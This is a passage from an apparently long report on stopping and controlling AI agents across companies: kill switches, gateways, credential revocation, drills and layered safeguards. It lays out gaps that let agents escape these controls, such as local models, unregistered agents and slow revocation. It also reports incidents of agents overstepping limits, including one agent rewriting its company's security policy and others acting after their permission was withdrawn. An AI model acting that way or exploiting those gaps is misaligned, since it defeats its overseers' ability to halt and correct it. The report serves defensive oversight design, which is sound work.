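The design would face two further problems between companies. The software that runs an agent must send the agent's plan to the reasoning plane before the agent acts on it, and the supplier has little reason to submit its agent's plans to a customer. The records would also be spread across several clouds. Tallam's log format lets an auditor work out which records are missing, but the auditor would still have to get them from companies that might use another format or refuse to share them.

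### Cutting an agent off from its model

The checks so far apply to an agent's tools, but every agent also needs a model to choose its next action. On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike released an AI Kill Switch that uses this dependence. Two months earlier, the company had told SiliconANGLE that it had no kill switch in the form customers might expect.

EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that an administrator can now block an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's gateway or another company's gateway that the customer has connected. The switch doesn't shut down the model for anyone else. CrowdStrike is still developing controls that would act on endpoints, clouds, identities, online services and browsers. It says it will soon be able to terminate an agent on the endpoint, but has given no date.

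CrowdStrike's press release is less accurate than the summary of its blog post. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", keep it from restarting and cut off its network access. A customer who relied on that description could be badly surprised during an incident. The blog summary (CrowdStrike, 2026) presents the product release as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

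Like a control in the chip, the switch stops new decisions but can't recall a payment order that the harness has already received. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research company Gartner, called the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". She added that it will help only if someone detects the problem quickly and the agent's environment is covered.

The switch also has to be on the route that the agent's traffic takes. CrowdStrike (2026) acknowledged in June that companies' AI traffic is spread over several gateways, interfaces and models, and connected its detection product to gateways from eight partners, including Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Kong. An employee who enters a personal access key in a coding agent can still reach the model directly, unless the employer blocks that connection. The supplier's agent uses the supplier's own route, which the employer can't block.

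The company that runs the model can close all these routes at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. A withdrawal like this affects every agent that depends on the model, in any cloud and with any harness, whether or not the agents' owners cooperate.

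In that respect, access to a leading model comes closer to a shared lowest layer than anything else now in use. But it is a very blunt control, because withdrawing a model cuts off legitimate and malicious users alike. To stop one harmful agent, the AI company would have to distinguish that agent's requests from those of all its customers. Even then, an agent whose harness can switch to another company's model may continue with little interruption.

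Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Slashdot, quoting Quartz, reports that the bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

This kind of control doesn't cover open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer can stop offering the file but can't delete copies already downloaded. If an agent and a small model run on the same laptop, the model call never reaches a gateway or an AI company.

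An open-weight model in a commercial cloud is easier to stop, because the cloud company can close the customer's account, but the customer can then run the same model on another cloud. People who intend to use agents for crime have a strong reason to choose a model that nobody can withdraw, even if it is less capable. Cutting off access therefore works best against mistakes and hijacked agents in companies that use hosted models, and worst against determined attackers.

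### Agents that never reach the gateway

Of the layers examined so far, a gateway for tool calls provides the most visibility, because it receives the account number, the amount and the agent's identity before encryption hides them. It still needs a trustworthy list of accounts, but a company can supply one.

A gateway can also act before a call goes through, because it can hold the call until it has made a decision. The control plane behind it is slower, because an administrator first has to learn about a problem, and a command to stop an agent in another cloud takes effect only when that cloud's owner carries it out.

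How well a check resists tampering depends on where it runs. A gateway on a separate server is out of the agent's reach, while hooks in the harness are safe only if the agent can't change its own software. Permissions to administer the control plane are a greater danger. In the incident that CrowdStrike's chief executive described, an agent rewrote its company's security policy, and all it needed was an identity with permission to edit the policy. Anyone who takes over a control plane could give every agent in the company new permissions, and if the control plane fails, every agent could stop.

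The employer has clear authority over its own agents and credentials. It can refuse to pay the supplier or cancel the token it gave the supplier's agent, but it can't cancel credentials the supplier issued. Registry sync doesn't change this, because it works only where the employer already has an account and the other vendor accepts its commands.

Coverage is the weak point, because an unregistered agent is never checked. One CrowdStrike customer had 18,000 active agents but had approved only 300. Sensors on laptops can find many of the others, but that doesn't route their calls through the gateway.

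The employer can close some of the other routes. If only the gateway holds the bank credentials, no agent can pay an invoice through the bank without using the gateway. Internal tools can refuse any call that lacks a token from the control plane, and the company's firewall can block direct connections to AI companies. These measures make the gateway hard to avoid for actions that need the employer's credentials or network. They don't stop an agent running a downloaded model on an employee's own laptop from logging in to the supplier's website with the employee's password and placing an order in the company's name.

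## Choosing a combination and testing it

None of the four layers would have stopped both the false invoice and the unregistered agent on the employee's laptop, so the employer has to combine several. The simplest way to choose is to start from the harm that nobody could undo, and work back to someone who can refuse it:

1. List every hop in the run and who owns the machine, the credentials and the logs there.
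2. Mark the effects that nobody can undo.
3. For each of these effects, find a point that receives enough information to recognise it beforehand and whose owner has the right to refuse it.
4. Name the person who can revoke each credential, and find out how long a revocation takes to work.
5. Run drills that imitate the failures the plan should survive.

The bearings order has five hops and at least four owners. For the second step, Tallam sorts actions into fully reversible, partly reversible and irreversible, and requires explicit authorisation for irreversible ones. The purchase order is partly reversible, since the supplier may accept a cancellation, but the payment and the disclosure of customers' addresses are irreversible.

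The payment has two suitable points, the gateway that holds the bank credentials and the bank itself. Both receive the account number and the amount before any money moves. The addresses have only one, the employer's gateway, because once the list has been sent, only the supplier can stop it from going further. If no point is suitable, the employer should change the task, for example by sending placeholders instead of the addresses, or leave that step to a person.

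In the fourth step, the employer finds that only the supplier and the bank can cancel the credentials they issued, so it needs a contact at each company who will answer at night. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing revocation into a contract as a "legal kill switch". Revoking an agent's authority would also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, and the contract would set the legal status of anything the agent attempted afterwards. The contract could determine who bears the cost of an order placed after the employer withdrew permission, though it couldn't stop the agent from placing one.

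*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the register of agents use four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an administrator can stop an agent without deleting the records that investigators will want. It also recommends a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to payments without any change to its code.

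### The four candidates at each hop

The verdicts below answer one question: could the employer use this layer to refuse a harmful action at this hop before it takes effect?

| Hop | Kernel monitoring | Controls in AI chips | Attested execution | Control plane and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | Yes: the employer owns the kernel and can block files, programs and connections | No: the agent's tools run on an ordinary processor | Little use: the employer already controls the machine | Partly: an unregistered agent can avoid the gateway |
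| Model call | Partly: the employer's kernel can block the connection but can't interpret the request | No: only a licensing authority could stop the chips, and would stop them for everyone | Partly: a report can show which model answered, but not that the answer is right | Yes, for agents whose model traffic uses the gateway |
| Orchestrator in the employer's tenant | Partly: the kernel can confine the orchestrator, but false and genuine payments look alike | No: the orchestrator can run without a GPU | Partly: it protects a check from the agent, but someone must supply the account list | Yes: the gateway reads the account number before the order leaves |
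| Supplier's agent | No: the supplier owns the kernel | No: the employer has no say over the chips | Partly: the employer can withhold data from unapproved software | Partly: the employer can withhold data but can't stop the agent |
| Payment at the bank | No: the bank owns the kernel | No: a payment system needs no AI chip | Not yet: the bank doesn't ask for a report on the orchestrator | Partly: it works only if no agent can get bank credentials elsewhere |

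The gateway works best, but only for agents that use it. A sensible combination for this employer is therefore a gateway with an account list, plus kernel sensors on the laptops and in the cloud tenant to find agents that bypass the gateway and to block their direct connections. Attestation is worth adding before the employer sends the addresses, if the supplier has suitable processors. Chip controls are tools for governments and give the employer nothing to install.

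### Points that many agents share

The table leaves out three parties that agents on many machines depend on: the company that supplies the model, whoever issues the credentials, and the owner of the resource the agents act on.

The AI company receives the text of the invoice and returns the payment order, so it has far more information than a kernel. But it doesn't know which account belongs to the supplier, and the harness carries out the order on another machine. Errico describes a way for customers to control tool calls when the AI company also hosts the agent, as with ChatGPT. Before each call, the company would send the details to the customer's policy service and wait for its decision. This would cover agents that no customer's gateway can reach, although customers would have to trust the company to do it for every tool. It wouldn't help with the orchestrator, because the employer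 runs it.

Credentials are harder to replace than models. An agent may be able to switch to another AI company in seconds, but it can't easily get another login to the employer's bank account. However, the issuer of a credential usually approves a period of access and doesn't receive the individual actions. Each company in the run also issues its own credentials, so there is no common issuer. Even within one company, the controls for agents are less mature than those for people. A Microsoft blog post says its access policies for agent identities come with "very limited controls" compared with those for users and ordinary software.

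The resource owner is in the best position to check whether an approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that an agent often reads an approval, prepares its request and acts later, by which time someone may have withdrawn the approval. The service that makes the change should therefore check the approval in the same operation. In one test, coding agents fixed bugs and then tried to publish the fixes after losing permission. A service that checked only the state of the code published all twelve fixes, while one that also checked the approval published none. In eleven of the twelve cases where the approval check blocked publication, the agent then published to a test area where it still had permission, as its instructions suggested. The approval check took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler check.

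For the bearings payment, the bank runs this service. Money leaves the employer's account only through the bank, whichever agent requests it, so a check there also covers an unregistered agent with a downloaded model and a stolen password. No kernel, chip or gateway covers every agent that could request the payment. The employer would have to give the bank a list of suppliers' accounts, and the bank would have to agree to enforce it.

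A check by the resource owner comes closer than any lower layer to what the kernel does for one machine, but it covers only one kind of effect. The bank can't protect the supplier's ordering website, which needs its own check. The employer controls the customers' addresses only until the list leaves its systems. Controlling an agent that can act on fifty services this way takes fifty checks, run by different owners.

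### How much gets through

Two simple calculations show how quickly small gaps add up. Suppose the employer's registry covers 95 percent of its agents, the gateway receives 90 percent of those agents' calls, and unregistered agents never use it. If all agents make calls equally often, the share of calls that someone checks is:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5 percent

Out of 10,000 calls a day, 1,450 would go unchecked. If the unregistered agents were five times as active as the others, the checked share would fall to about 71 percent. The registry figure may be optimistic. At the CrowdStrike customer that had approved 300 of its 18,000 agents, a registry of approved agents would cover less than 2 percent of them. If attackers can choose their route, the checked share of attacks would be lower than the 85.5 percent for calls, because they will use an unchecked route.

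The other calculation concerns time. If an agent makes 20 calls a minute with a token that nobody can recall for 15 minutes, it can still make:

20 × 15 = 300 calls

If one call in fifty is a payment, that is six payments after the employer decided to stop the agent.

Fifteen minutes is a realistic figure. Microsoft has a system that tells services such as Exchange and SharePoint when an administrator revokes a user's access. Microsoft aims for the message to arrive almost at once, but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. The system doesn't support guest accounts, which companies often give to outsiders. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers identities that belong to software only for requests to the Microsoft Graph interface, and only if the developer opts in. Where the system doesn't apply, a token lasts one hour by default, which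 is long enough for 1,200 calls.

Fast revocation also makes a missed revocation message more dangerous, because Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions where services can be notified at any time. If the message never arrived, an agent might be able to make as many as 33,600 calls. Administrators also need to know which action to use, since revoking a session takes minutes, while a change to an access policy or a group's membership can take up to a day.

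*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses a simpler remedy, making every token expire after about five minutes. That would limit the agent to 100 further calls even if no message got through. But every agent would have to renew its token twelve times an hour, and if the issuer failed, all of them would stop within five minutes.

### Four drills

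The employer should run the drills with test accounts at the bank and the supplier, so that no real money or goods move.

| Drill | What the testers do | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agent | Start a harmless agent on a laptop without registering it, and have it attempt a payment and an order | Either one succeeds, or nobody finds the agent within the agreed time |
| Revoked credential | Revoke an agent's credential in the middle of a task | The agent makes any change after the agreed deadline |
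| Failed gateway | Switch off the gateway, then switch it back on and switch off its policy service | A payment goes through, or payments stop and nobody receives an alert |
| Split policy | Give two owners facts that are each correct but don't justify the action together | Both owners' checks pass and the action goes ahead |

In the first drill, the agent should use a small model that runs on the laptop. Otherwise, a block on the AI company's address could stop the agent and hide the fact that no other control would have. Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* argues that controls in the kernel can detect and contain an agent that never registered. Tigera sells such controls, and this drill is an easy way to check whether they work on the employer's own machines.

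In the second drill, the testers must look for changes in the system that the agent was trying to change. A report that the revocation was successful is not enough, as Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) found in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. They separate six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It places a message in a queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
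5. Every gateway begins to refuse the credential.
6. No further effects occur.

In their experiment, two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the first four stages looked complete, but 112 of 225 later calls took effect. The number means little, because it is the number of calls the researchers had assigned to the four cut-off gateways, but the result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on a second set of machines. When they gave a live agent ten tasks under similar conditions, it made 145 changes after its permission had ended.

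Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already handed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and confirms that the local program has exited. But a message is still waiting in another company's queue, and a worker there later acts on it. To rule this out, each company has to set a barrier on its own system and account for everything it accepted earlier. If one company can't provide that evidence, Zhu and Wang's method reports the result as indeterminate, however long the controller waits. The employer's testers should do the same, and not count a supplier's silence as a pass.

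The agent's own stop button needs testing too. Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Five of them can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, when an agent started two actions in parallel, the second could go ahead while the first waited for approval. The drill should therefore include two parallel payments, with a pause on only one. Khan also found actions that finished after the operator had cancelled the run or its time limit had passed. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework, which blocked every violation in the tests, provided all effects had to pass through it.

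A revocation can also stop work that is still permitted. *VERA* (2026) requires that an agent stay active if it has another valid source of permission. If the orchestrator also works for a second department, the testers should check that the second department's orders continue.

Before the third drill, the testers should confirm that the gateway works. Following a test in Errico's specification, they can set a rule that forbids an action, attempt the action, and check that nothing happened and that the system recorded the refusal. Then they break the gateway. Errico forbids any mode that lets actions through unchecked when the system fails, and by default a decision that takes too long counts as a refusal. Testers should slow the policy service down as well as switch it off, because software may treat a late answer differently from no answer. While the gateway is blocking everything, the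 employer can't pay anyone through its agents, so it needs a manual way to pay urgent bills, with credentials that no agent can reach.

The fourth drill can begin inside the company, with an example adapted from Santos-Grueiro. An employee approves the first version of an invoice, which has the genuine account number. A second version arrives with a different number. A manager approves it, then notices the change and withdraws the approval. The approval system correctly reports a live approval, and the invoice system correctly reports that version two is current. A payment service that queries the two systems separately would pay version two, even though its approval was withdrawn. To prevent this, both answers have to refer to the same approval, and the payment service has to check them together when it pays.

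Two companies could run the same drill, modeled on the case of the customer delivery list that passed two sets of rules and still ended up on a freight exchange. With the supplier's agreement, the employer sends a list of invented customers whose addresses it controls, then checks whether the list appears on the exchange. If it does, each company's own controls may still have worked as intended.

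### One point or several

Some designers want a single decision point. In Tallam's architecture, one component decides for all of a company's controls, which currently decide separately, each with partial information. Khan's single gate outside the framework is based on similar reasoning. A single point makes it clear who is responsible for a decision and where to order a stop, which is very important when an agent makes 20 calls a minute.

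The drawback is that a single failure or abuse reaches everyone. Tallam accepts that an attacker taking over the deciding component "would be catastrophic", and relies on records kept elsewhere to reveal the takeover afterwards. An honest mistake can be nearly as bad, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in July 2024. If the agents of many companies depended on one control point, its owner could halt a competitor's business or read its orders, and a government could compel the owner to do either.

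Vendors of security platforms mostly recommend layered defenses. Red Hat recommends six layers, from a hardened operating platform to a separate identity for each agent, each designed on the assumption that an attacker has already broken through the one above. Tigera recommends rules at both the gateway and the kernel, because each covers gaps in the other. Both companies sell what they recommend, but independent researchers often agree. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no single layer is sufficient, and its minimum set of defenses includes human review of irreversible actions.

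The case for using several layers is that, if they fail independently, an attack gets through with a probability equal to the product of their individual miss rates (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on independence. They write about methods for training safe AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but in 10 percent of cases if they always failed together.

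Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on agents' actions. The test set had 560 actions that a check should block. One check was a list of 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both would miss, if independent | Both did miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
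| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers, *n*. If P is the share of actions that both checks missed and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, then:

n = ln P / ln g

For the two language models, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 gives about 1.3, so the second model added roughly a third of a layer. The rules and the model together come to about two layers. Making one check more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule list's own misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three language models had let through.

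These figures come from fixed examples, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rule list missed more than half of a set of examples from outside what the rules usually cover. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a key question still unanswered is whether the layers around agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

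Layers can also share an owner. Red Hat offers its six layers as one platform, and Tigera translates rules from one policy language for both the gateway and the kernel. Sharing rules saves work and keeps the gateway and kernel consistent, but both may enforce a bad rule. An agent or intruder with permission to edit the rules could weaken both at once.

The two sides are easier to reconcile for stopping an agent than for permitting its actions. One person in each company can have the power to order a stop, and the gateway, the credential issuer and the bank can each carry it out. If that person orders a stop by mistake, work halts but can usually resume. Permission for an irreversible action, such as sending money, is better split so that one mistaken approval isn't enough to allow it.

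Splitting control between two layers helps only if they rely on different information. In the bearings order, any number of layers could pass the false payment if none of them has the supplier's real account number. Giving both the gateway and the bank a list of accounts fixes this, but if both lists come from the same finance database, one false entry defeats both. A better second check is for the bank to hold the first payment to any new account until someone phones the supplier, using a number from an old contract, not the invoice.
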